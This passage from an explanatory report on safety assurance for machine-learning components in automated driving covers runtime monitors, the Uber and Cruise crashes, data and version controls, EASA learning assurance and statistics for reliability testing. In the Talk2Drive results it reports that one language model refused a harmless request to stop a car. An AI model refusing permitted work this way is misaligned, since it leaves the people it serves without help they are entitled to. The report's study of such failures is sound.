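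Both methods usually look only a short way ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work focuses on local goals such as avoiding collisions rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. This narrow focus can also make the vehicle unsafe, because a car that correctly refuses one manoeuvre after another may end up stopped on a level crossing.

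### The Sant'Anna experiments

Neural networks usually run on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, along with large software libraries, so their response times can vary widely. If that software freezes, the fallback controller must keep working. Separate computers would achieve this but take up space and power. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested a design that needs only one computer. They used a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network, and the other ran the monitor and the fallback controller. Only the second could command the motors. The separation also has security benefits.

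Their first test used a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to balance the rod upright. The researchers approximated the recoverable region with an ellipsoid and gave each state an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls to 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. When the researchers pushed the rod, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback controller restored balance, and the network then resumed control.

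In 10,000 measurements, the full loop through the network took up to 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds. A longer test could easily show a longer delay, although a late answer should only trigger the fallback. The monitor checked the current state instead of the predicted one, which was a more serious shortcut because in principle a single bad command could carry the rod beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk but accepted it because processing time was limited, their ellipsoid was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

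In the second test, a small wheeled rover drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. A network steered it using laser-scanner distances, and the monitor defined three zones around the rover. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the monitor reduced its speed and it completed the course without a collision.

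These experiments show that the design can work on ordinary embedded hardware, but they are demonstrations and provide no failure rate. In normal driving the network could not command more than 1 m/s, so the two speed limits could take effect only when the researchers raised its speed. They also kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. A further limitation, which matters for cars, is that the network and the monitor both used distances from the same laser scanner, so a fault in the scanner could give both wrong inputs even though their software was isolated.

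The rover could stop whenever something went wrong, but the pendulum needed active control to keep its rod from falling. Many systems are more like the pendulum. An aircraft in flight needs a fallback that keeps it flying, and a car on a motorway needs one that can at least keep steering.

### Large models as checked assistants

Zheng and colleagues extend these ideas to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as those that process language and images. Their proposal, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, is based on separating capability from authority. A powerful model may interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but its suggestions affect the car only after passing independent checks.

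The stack has three parts that prepare evidence, and a fourth that runs on the vehicle:

- **Architecture:** foundation models help to turn sensor data into an explicit "symbolic world model", a description of objects, their relations and the uncertainty about them, which other software can check.
- **Testing:** engineers compare the behaviour of the whole system with written requirements, and use the failures they find to set thresholds for the monitors.
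- **Verification:** formal tools prove properties of the parts simple enough for proof, such as interfaces and the fallback controller.
- **Runtime assurance:** a Simplex design applies the resulting limits while the vehicle operates.

Suppose a road worker holds up a stop sign. A model that processes images and language might add "temporary stop instruction, probably for our lane" to the world model. Conventional software would check that the entry makes sense and apply the rule for stopping, and a guard would limit what the car could do. Engineers could also ask a language model to draft the rule, which would be the third use in TR 5469. Zheng and colleagues want a separate tool to check such a draft wherever "correct" can be formally defined.

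The proposal is a research agenda, and the paper does not test the complete stack on a vehicle. The main difficulty, which the paper itself identifies, is that the world model may be wrong. If it omits a pedestrian, the downstream software may process the model correctly and still produce wrong results for the actual street.

Supporters of end-to-end driving, which uses a single network from camera to controls, would go further and say that the explicit world model is part of the problem. A list of objects with positions and speeds omits many cues, such as a pedestrian's glance or a tired cyclist's wobble. A network trained as a whole can use those cues without anyone having to define them, and nobody has to write rules for every strange situation on the road. Its training can also reward good driving directly, whereas a team that trains a detector separately may improve its benchmark score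 without making the car safer.

This is a strong argument about capability, but engineers still need a way to show that the resulting system is safe. If an end-to-end car runs a stop sign, they may be unable to tell whether the network missed the sign or detected it and failed to stop. The two approaches can be combined, since a Simplex guard can check the car's movements without access to the network's internals. An end-to-end driver with an independent collision guard is a reasonable design. Where safety depends on what something means, as with a stop sign, the guard needs its own source of that meaning, so an explicit world model, or at least a map, is hard to avoid.

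### Uber in Tempe: a fallback that came too late

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an automated driving system, a human operator behind the wheel and Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. The report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, explains why none of the three prevented the crash.

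The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert during the pause. When it ended, the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

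The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the pause's effect. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the system's maximum, as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, compared with about 37 mph if it had braked equally hard after the pause. In practice the benefit of braking immediately would have been smaller, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up.

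The human fallback also failed, because the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from its cars. A design that relies on a human fallback therefore needs evidence of how people behave after many uneventful hours, as well as evidence that they can take over in a demonstration.

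Volvo's emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nobody had designed the brake unit to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. Even so, Volvo's braking was close to the independent guard used in a Simplex architecture. It was valuable because a separate team had built it, but to keep it active, the two teams would have had to work together on the radars and brakes. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and allowed its own system to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

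This failure gives some support to both sides of the argument about end-to-end driving. The rule that discarded the woman's movements was part of the hand-designed logic between perception and prediction, which end-to-end training removes. But investigators could reconstruct the failure almost step by step because the system had recorded explicit classifications and predicted paths.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback that caused harm

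On 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi (Fortune, 2024). The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

Pulling over was intended to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable state a system is meant to reach when it cannot continue. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the engineering consultancy Exponent's finding that three errors led to the decision. The car had lost track of the woman, misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, and failed to detect that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. Any one of these facts, correctly detected, would have been a good reason for the car to stay where it was.

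Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, the car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still, according to the company's description quoted in the summary closing NHTSA's investigation (NHTSA, 2025). Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still in this case.

A fallback also has a recoverable region, and the car must be able to determine whether it is inside that region. Pulling over is only safe if nobody is under or beside the vehicle, and the taxi had to check this with the same perception software that had just misinterpreted the collision. Staying put requires much less information, so it is usually better after an impact that the car cannot identify. It should not be a general rule, though, because a stationary car can be a serious hazard in a fast lane or on a railway line.

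### Fallbacks for the stop-sign car

A car therefore needs several fallbacks and a way of choosing between them. For each one, the safety team can write down what has to be true for it to work, and whether the car could still check this after the failure that made it necessary:

| Fallback | It works if | It is a poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | The remaining sensors can see far enough for the lower speed. | Traffic behind is much faster. |
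| Brake hard in lane | The road has the expected grip, and following drivers have room. | The only evidence of danger is a sensor prone to false alarms. |
| Remain stationary | The car is already somewhere it can safely wait. | It is on a level crossing or in a fast lane. |
| Pull over | The car knows its lane and that the space around and beneath it is clear. | It has just hit something that it cannot identify. |
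| Hand over to a human | The person is attentive and has several seconds to respond. | The danger is about a second away. |

Slowing down is the most useful of these for a detector that performs poorly in low sun. In the earlier example, glare delayed detection until the car was 20 metres from the stop line, which is much too late at 50 km/h. At 34 km/h, the car can stop comfortably within those 20 metres, even with a half-second delay.

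However, the car must already have slowed to 34 km/h when it gets there. Slowing from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres, including the delay, so the car has to react to the glare at least 44 metres before the line. It cannot yet detect the sign and may have no map, so it cannot determine where that point is. The safe rule is to slow down as soon as the glare becomes heavy, on every road where a stop sign could appear. This will annoy drivers behind on many sunny evenings and increase the risk of rear-end collisions, which the team has to include when it compares this fallback with the alternatives.

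## Controlling data, training and model versions

A team that wants fewer slowdowns on sunny evenings will probably collect more low-sun images and retrain the detector. To find out whether this worked, the team needs to know what was in the data, whether the labels were right, and whether the car runs the model the testers examined.

### Turning the ODD into data requirements

In a learned component, data does part of the job of a written specification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Omitting faded signs from the training set therefore has much the same effect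 as omitting a requirement.

Engineers can expose such gaps by writing data requirements. They start with the ODD and work out what each condition means for the component's input. EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives the component its own ODD, which can include properties of the camera image such as brightness, contrast and blur. Werner and colleagues explain that this ODD needs finer detail than the system-level one because it determines the data requirements. For example, Hawkins's table for the sign detector has glare angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Those steps are too coarse if misses rise sharply when the sun is within 10 degrees of the sign, because images taken at 5 and 14 degrees could both count as "0".

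Hawkins groups the data requirements under four headings.

**Relevance** requires that the images be representative of those from the car's own camera and that the signs be ones found on UK roads. The example data consisted of about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 classes of sign. The team removed signs that do not apply in the UK, and accepted a different camera because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. However, the remaining data may still lack some British signs, and lenses may flare differently even when the cameras have the same resolution. EASA lists a change of camera between development and operation as a source of bias. A simple check would be to mount both cameras on one car for a few sunny evenings and compare the detector's results.

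**Accuracy.** Each labelled box must enclose the whole sign, even when something hides part of it.

The balance requirement is that every sign in the UK regulations must have the same number of samples. To get closer to this, the team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. The regulations define far more than 43 signs, so the result still falls well short of the requirement as written. It would be better to change the requirement openly and record why.

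**Completeness** requires the data to include each viable combination of the conditions in the table, such as a damaged sign in heavy rain and darkness.

### Finding gaps

The completeness requirement is much harder to meet than it looks. If 52,000 images were spread evenly, each of the 43 classes would have about 1,200, but the table has 1,728 combinations of conditions. Even if every stop-sign image showed a different combination, about 30% of the combinations would have no stop-sign image. Some combinations are impossible, but somebody has to decide which ones and record why.

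EASA instead asks for performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Hawkins's table contains 183 pairs of levels, such as "heavy rain and dark". Holding back a fifth of the images for testing gives the team about 240 stop signs, enough for at least 15 examples of every pair if evenly spread. Testing pairs can miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine, so it also makes sense to add suspected combinations by hand. Hawkins's verification data includes one such case, an obscured sign in fog and low light.

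Counting images in each cell of a table reveals only gaps in conditions that somebody thought to list. EASA points out that nobody can list every possible background. It suggests reducing each image to a few numbers and plotting the results, so that people can look for dense clusters and empty areas. It warns that judging completeness usually takes several methods and a lot of expert work.

Hawkins's team found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. It used mathematical models to create fog and generative AI to create glare and rain, then checked random samples. Synthetic images can fill a gap in the dataset without teaching the detector much about real weather. The team could test their value by keeping some real low-sun images out of training and checking whether the detector does better on them after synthetic glare is added to the training data. If the same generator supplies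 both the training and the test images, a good score may only show that the detector has learned the generator's version of glare.

Data can also go out of date. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a learned component that estimates the charge in a car battery. They stress that training data reflects the conditions when it was collected and cannot guarantee validity later. Those conditions change as the battery ages, and for the sign detector they could change with a new camera supplier.

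### Seven controls

| Control | Evidence it leaves | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The source, place, date, camera and weather for each image | The set has few low-sun images, or they all come from one road. |
| Labelling | Written rules, labellers' training records and results of spot checks | Labellers skipped half-hidden signs. |
| Separation of datasets | A list of the signs and journeys in each set | The same sign appears in training and testing. |
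| Training record | Code, settings, starting weights, random seeds and training curves | Nobody can reproduce the model, or it depended on a lucky run. |
| Model selection | Results for every candidate and the reason for the choice | The chosen model has the best average but misses more signs in glare. |
| Conversion to the car's computer | An image-by-image comparison before and after | Rounding or different pre-processing has changed the detections. |
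| Configuration baseline | Exact versions of everything to which the evidence applies | The car runs a combination that nobody tested. |

**Labels.** Hawkins's team trained its labellers and checked a random sample of their boxes. If a reviewer checks 300 random labels and finds no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if half-hidden signs make up 5% of the data, only about 15 of them will be in the sample, and their error rate could be as high as 18%. Reviewers should therefore sample difficult conditions separately. If one approach in 1,000 in the test set has a wrong label, these errors alone could produce ten times as many apparent failures as the detector's limit of one in 10,000 allows.

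**Leakage** of test data into training makes a test overstate a model's ability. Suppose the camera records each sign in 30 successive frames, and the team randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. The chance that all 30 frames of a sign end up in the same set is about one in 800, so nearly every sign in the test will also appear in the training data, in frames taken a few metres earlier or later.

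EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other sets, but if each frame counts as a separate data point, frames of the same sign can still end up in both the test set and another set. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class without saying whether frames of one sign stay together. The team should divide the data by physical sign, or preferably by road and day, and then search for near-identical images across the sets. People outside the development team create the final test data, but the safety engineers still need to tell them which conditions matter.

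**Training.** Hawkins's developers started with a network from an autonomous truck, which saves time and computing power. In the development log, they justified this choice by saying that the two vehicles encounter similar driving scenes. A reviewer can challenge that reason, for instance because a truck's camera probably sits higher, but only if the log records the reason. EASA also wants evidence that training gives stable results when the random starting point or a few data points change. If one run in five produces a detector that struggles in low sun, the next retraining could produce another. Training records can also help investigators trace data poisoning.

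When a team chooses the best-scoring model from many candidates, its score is likely to be too good because the choice favours lucky candidates. Suppose 50 candidates each have a true miss rate of 5%, and the team tests them on 240 stop signs. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will probably miss only about 2%. Candidates tend to fail on the same difficult images, which reduces this effect but is unlikely to remove it. This is one reason Hawkins uses a separate dataset for final verification.

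Among the candidates that meet the requirements, he selects a "Pareto optimal" model, meaning that no other candidate has both fewer missed signs and fewer false detections. Several models may qualify, so the developers need the safety engineers to explain how the harm from a missed sign compares with the harm from a needless stop.

The trained model may be too large or slow for the car's computer, so engineers often convert it by removing some of its weights or storing them with less precision. Suppose the detector reports a sign only if its confidence is at least 0.50, and the conversion lowers its confidence in distant signs from 0.51 to 0.49. The first detection may come three frames later. At 10 frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres in that time, almost half of the 9-metre margin in the earlier braking example.

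Mean average precision, the score in Hawkins's use case, might not reveal the problem. It depends on how the model ranks its detections, so it stays the same if confidence falls evenly across all of them. Comparing individual detections at the threshold used in the car would show the change.

The configuration baseline ties this evidence to one exact combination of data, code, model, hardware and settings. EASA wants it to cover the model, the collected data, all three datasets and the tools that transformed them. Pre-processing is easy to forget because, as Skoglund and colleagues explain, conventional pre-processing code falls under ISO 26262 while the model falls under ISO/PAS 8800. Separate teams may therefore control versions of the code and the model. If an engineer raises the confidence threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, the weights and their version number stay the same, but the old test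 results no longer apply.

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, makes such changes easy to detect. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes systems that combine the hashes of datasets, scripts, settings and weights into one overall code. If anyone changes a file, the overall code no longer matches the recorded one. Hashes identify files but don't measure their quality, so a badly labelled dataset can still have a valid hash.

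### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. It adapts the traditional V-shaped development process into a W, which is easiest to picture as two Vs side by side:

1. **Down:** engineers set requirements for the component and its data, prepare the datasets, plan the training and train the model.
2. **Up:** they test the trained model on data that played no part in training.
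3. **Down:** they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
4. **Up:** they repeat the tests on that computer and with the real sensors, review whether the data and tests covered the whole ODD, and check the original requirements.

The second V exists because a model that performs well on a developer's computer may perform worse after conversion. EASA also expects teams to repeat steps often. If a poor test result leads the team to correct its data or training settings, the old test set may no longer be independent, and the team may need a new one. Replacing a test set that contains rare conditions is expensive, so teams should not use their final test data to settle routine design questions.

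One of EASA's objectives is hard to meet with current mathematics. It asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much a model's error rate in operation can differ from its error rate in training. A classic version is

gap < √{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *n*}

where *n* is the number of independent training examples, *d* measures how flexible that family of models is, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 41,600 images (80% of Hawkins's German data), *d* = 10,000 and *δ* = 1%, the gap could be as large as 71 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion images, and *d* is usually much larger for modern networks. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set to obtain better ones.

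The process gives developers objectives but, as Werner and colleagues complain, few methods for achieving them. Their framework provides methods for some of the early steps, from describing the system's use to defining the component's ODD, and they tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

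### What ordinary MLOps leaves out

Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is a set of practices and tools for building, releasing and running models reliably. It overlaps with learning assurance, and EASA recommends version control and automated pipelines. Ordinary MLOps lets engineers trace which model is running and how it got there, but it doesn't necessarily show why that model is safe enough for a particular car.

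*Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 web sources written for practitioners. Of these, 53 recommended mature automated pipelines for building, testing and releasing models. Nine recommended automatic rollback when a new model performs worse than the old one, six recommended human approval before release, and four recommended a model registry for reproducibility and governance. The counts indicate what practitioners write about rather than what they do. The review deliberately left out guidelines on data management.

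Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies covering the whole lifecycle. Their map of where the proposed controls apply has 34 entries for deployment, 30 for monitoring and only one for labelling. Their search favoured operational methods, so some imbalance was likely, but labelling still seems neglected, given that labelling choices can lead a model to ignore half-hidden signs. They also found many prototypes but few evaluations in long-term production. One of the studies examined 53,925 open-source repositories and found that developers adopted simple experiment trackers much more often than tools for checking models after deployment.

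Suppose a new version of a detector raises the overall score from 0.92 to 0.93 but fails on one low-sun approach in 300, up from one in 1,000. A pipeline that checks only whether the score exceeds 0.90 will release it. A safety lifecycle starts with the claim that the detector fails on at most one low-sun approach in 1,000, records which version and test results support that claim, and blocks the new version because its failure rate exceeds the limit.

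Automatic rollback can also create an untested combination if it restores the model without the other settings. For example, the old detector may have been safe only with the old speed limit in glare.

The two approaches work well together if the pipeline checks safety limits and stores the evidence automatically. Nirujan and colleagues describe several designs that block a model's release when required evidence is missing. Someone outside the development team should still set the limits, because developers under pressure to release a model will be tempted to loosen them.

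### When another company trained the model

All of these controls depend on the team being able to inspect the data and training. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model usually can't. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, describe this as a split between "upstream" developers, who build the model without a particular car in mind, and "downstream" companies, which have to show that the model is safe in a car.

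In June 2026 the researchers reported tests of Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns spoken requests into driving commands. One program transcribes the driver's words, a language model interprets them, and the software runs the chosen command. The researchers spoke 30 requests to each of four models, ten each for motorway, junction and parking situations. They compared the chosen commands with those from simple keyword rules.

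| Language model | Mean response time | Longest response time | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 43 metres in 3.1 seconds, which is more than the stopping distance in the earlier example. In 105 seconds it travels nearly 1.5 kilometres. When a researcher said "Stop here please" at a junction, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three models selected the stop command. In the Claude run, the transcription program returned no words for "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the system still selected a move to the left lane.

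Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen and do not estimate how often they do. The agreement scores are particularly hard to interpret because a model can agree with the keyword rules and still choose the wrong command. For "Please speed up", the rules and all four models chose a left lane change. The researchers also spoke the commands again for each model, and the transcription errors varied between runs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may be faster and make different mistakes. The study's conclusion that models with built-in reasoning are "entirely unsuitable" for cars therefore seems too broad.

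Each model version needs its own evidence, so newer models do not remove the supplier problem. For an off-the-shelf model, EASA wants the buyer to build an independent test set, disable unused functions, and check that the model's intended use and operating conditions match the new application. The buyer can use the supplier's documents as evidence about training, but if those documents are inadequate, the buyer has to meet the training objectives another way. A supplier of a general-purpose model is unlikely to reveal enough to meet these requirements, so the buyer may have to keep the model out of the safety function.

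The purchase contract should at least fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep old versions available for investigations. The buyer's baseline must also include the prompt, since rewording it can change the car's behaviour. If the supplier hosts the model and can replace it without notice, the buyer has no stable baseline.

The safest approach is to limit what the model can control, as with the checked assistants that Zheng and colleagues propose. In Talk2Drive, the command "stop here" could bypass the language model and go to simple code that brings the car to a safe stop. A refusal by the model would then not prevent the stop, but the code would have to distinguish "stop here" from "don't stop here".

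## Testing the component and estimating its reliability

Once the team has fixed the configuration baseline, it can test that exact detector against its limits: at most one failed approach in 10,000 overall, and at most one in 1,000 in low sun. Several kinds of evidence can help show whether the detector meets these limits, and each depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

| Evidence | What it can show | What has to be true |
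|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | How often the detector misses signs like those in the test | The test has the same mix of situations as real use, the labels are right, and no test sign appears in training. |
| Scenario simulation | How the whole car behaves in rare or dangerous situations | Simulated images and road physics affect the car as real ones do. |
| Robustness test | How much fog, blur or damage the detector tolerates | The artificial changes resemble real ones. |
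| Formal verification | That no change within stated limits alters the network's answer | The limits cover the changes that matter, and the original answer was right. |
| Field data | How often failures happen in real use | Somebody notices the failures, and neither the detector nor its surroundings have changed since. |

In a simulator, a team can repeat the same approach to a sign thousands of times with the sun at different heights and see whether the car stops. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) accept such evidence if the team can justify the simulator's realism, covers enough scenarios and does some real tests to check the simulation. For the sign detector, the team could photograph a few hundred signs in real glare, recreate the same scenes in the simulator, and compare which signs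 the detector misses in the photographs and in the simulator.

A robustness test takes an image that the detector handles correctly and alters it until the detector fails. Formal verification proves mathematically that no alteration within certain limits can cause a failure. No test can show this, but verification works only for alterations that engineers can write as a formula. Dong and colleagues add that verification solvers scale poorly to large networks, and that hardly any network withstands every small change to every input. They consider it more useful to estimate what proportion of the altered images the network gets wrong.

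Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method that provides both test results and formal evidence, to measure how much artificial haze the sign detector can tolerate. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or more up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim is to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a competent human driver. Completing that argument still requires converting 0.5 on the haze scale into metres of visibility and measuring how well people spot signs at that distance.

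His verification data also includes extra images from the extremes of each condition. These are good for finding weaknesses, but the detector's miss rate on such a set is not its miss rate on the road. Field data has the right mix of situations, even if the detector runs in the background without controlling the car. However, misses are hard to find in field data, because if the detector overlooks a sign that is also absent from the map, the car's log looks the same as on a road with no sign. People therefore have to label a random sample of journeys, or at least check the places where human drivers stopped and the detector reported nothing.

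### How many signs without a miss?

Suppose the detector misses each sign with probability *p*, and a miss at one sign says nothing about the next. The chance that it finds all of *n* signs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a detector that only just reaches the limit to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level *C*, they set that chance to 1 − *C* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

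Showing with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 signs requires testing it on 2,995 signs without a miss. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. Dividing 3 by the required rate gives a good estimate of the number of signs needed.

The 95% means that a detector that misses exactly one sign in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of passing. A detector that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on what the team knew about it beforehand. If the team keeps retraining and repeating the test until a version passes, the chance of passing by luck grows with each attempt. After 14 attempts with versions exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one has passed is more than half.

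Even a detector that misses only one sign in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would fail this test 78% of the time. The team can allow one miss if it enlarges the test to about 47,400 signs in total, but it should decide whether to do so before the test begins.

Passing the overall test proves much less about performance in low sun. If 2% of the 29,956 signs are in low sun, the test includes about 600 of them, and detecting all 600 shows only that the miss rate in low sun is below about 1 in 200, while the requirement is 1 in 1,000. Showing that the component meets this requirement takes 2,995 low-sun signs. In ordinary driving, a car would have to pass about 150,000 signs to encounter that many, which would take 15,000 hours at 10 signs an hour, so the testers have to seek out signs in low sun.

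Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, regard random testing as feasible and credible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Each situation must be as likely in the test as in real use, and the testers must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The detector's limit is therefore about as strict as testing alone can support. Testing the whole car against its limit in the earlier example, one failure to stop in a million signs, would take about three million signs.

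### Why frames are not independent trials

In the earlier example, the car receives about 29 frames of each sign before it has to start stopping. A tester who counted frames would reach 2,995 after 104 signs. If the detector found the sign in every frame, the tester might claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. But applied to 104 signs, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 35.

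The formula multiplies 1 − *p* by itself once for every trial, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Frames of the same sign are not independent, because misses often persist through a whole approach. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per sign and *ρ* is the correlation between errors across those frames. With 29 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,995 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones.

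Results from separate approaches to road signs can also be dependent. Driving past the same sign 100 times reveals little about how the component handles other signs, and 20 signs along one road on one evening are all seen in similar sunlight. A cautious team would test on many different roads and days, and group the results by road and day when calculating its confidence.

### Weighting failures by frequency of use

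A team that goes looking for low-sun signs no longer has the same mix of situations as ordinary driving. It can correct for this by estimating the miss rate separately in each situation and weighting the results by the operational profile. Dong and colleagues turn this idea into a four-step method for classifiers:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
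2. Estimate how often real use will produce an input in each cell.
3. Estimate the chance of failure in each cell by testing random variations within it.
4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its frequency and add up the results, carrying the uncertainty in both through to the total.

In symbols, λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ, where λᵢ is the probability of failure in cell *i* and Opᵢ is the frequency of that cell.

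Suppose the sign detector misses 1 sign in 400 in low sun and 1 in 20,000 otherwise. If 2% of signs are in low sun, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.0025 + 0.98 × 0.00005, or just under 1 in 10,000. In a city with long east-west streets, where 6% of signs are in low sun, the same detector misses about 1 in 5,000. It meets the overall limit at 2% low sun but not at 6%, and it breaks the separate limit for low sun in both cases.

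Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells. In their simplest example, a network classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across cells is 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it during use raises the rate to 0.49%, because the network fails mostly near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points lie. The error on an ordinary test set is 1.8%. The method assumes that the whole dataset has the same mix of points as real use. If the test set does too, its error should estimate the same probability as the weighted rate, so the gap between 1.8% and 0.49% is a warning sign.

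One possible cause is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the network's own majority answer in those cells as correct, so a region where the network is consistently wrong would appear error-free. For the sign detector, such a region could contain a type of temporary sign that nobody photographed. Dong and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest paying people to label these regions. They also acknowledge that teams often balance their training data between classes, so it may not reflect real use, and that the assumption that errors in different cells are independent is hard to justify.

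Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all, so the method compresses each image into a few numbers, uses those to estimate frequencies, and tests small regions around a random sample of the images. The researchers tried this on a wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Extra training on deliberately altered images usually makes a network more robust, but here it reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The weighted estimate showed that this trade could make the network less reliable overall, so a team that looked only at robustness might have chosen the worse detector.

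### What a pooled estimate hides

Few teams can estimate probabilities for thousands of tiny cells. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses larger ones that people can name, such as fog at dawn or dusk. The method records how often the component succeeded and failed in each situation, and separately estimates how often that situation occurs. After *n* trials with *r* successes, the estimated success rate is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the uncertainty score is 2/(*n* + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the car assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

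In a simulation with eight invented situations, the method recovered the known failure rates after 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes with weather labels. They counted how many of the people in the images it found:

| Situation | People | Found | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
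| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise, but fog at dawn or dusk has almost no influence on it. If the detector had missed all 22 people there, the pooled figure would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. Combining the separate situations gives the same 65.3%, with about 21 times as much uncertainty. That is more honest, but the separate rows are more useful, because they tell the team where to collect data or restrict the ODD. (None of these figures means that a car would hit a third of pedestrians. The counts treat a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly ahead.)

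A sample of twenty-two people is small, but it is enough to suggest a real weakness. If each person counted as an independent trial, the 95% interval for the share found would be about 8% to 45%, well below the pooled figure. But some may have been standing together in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker.
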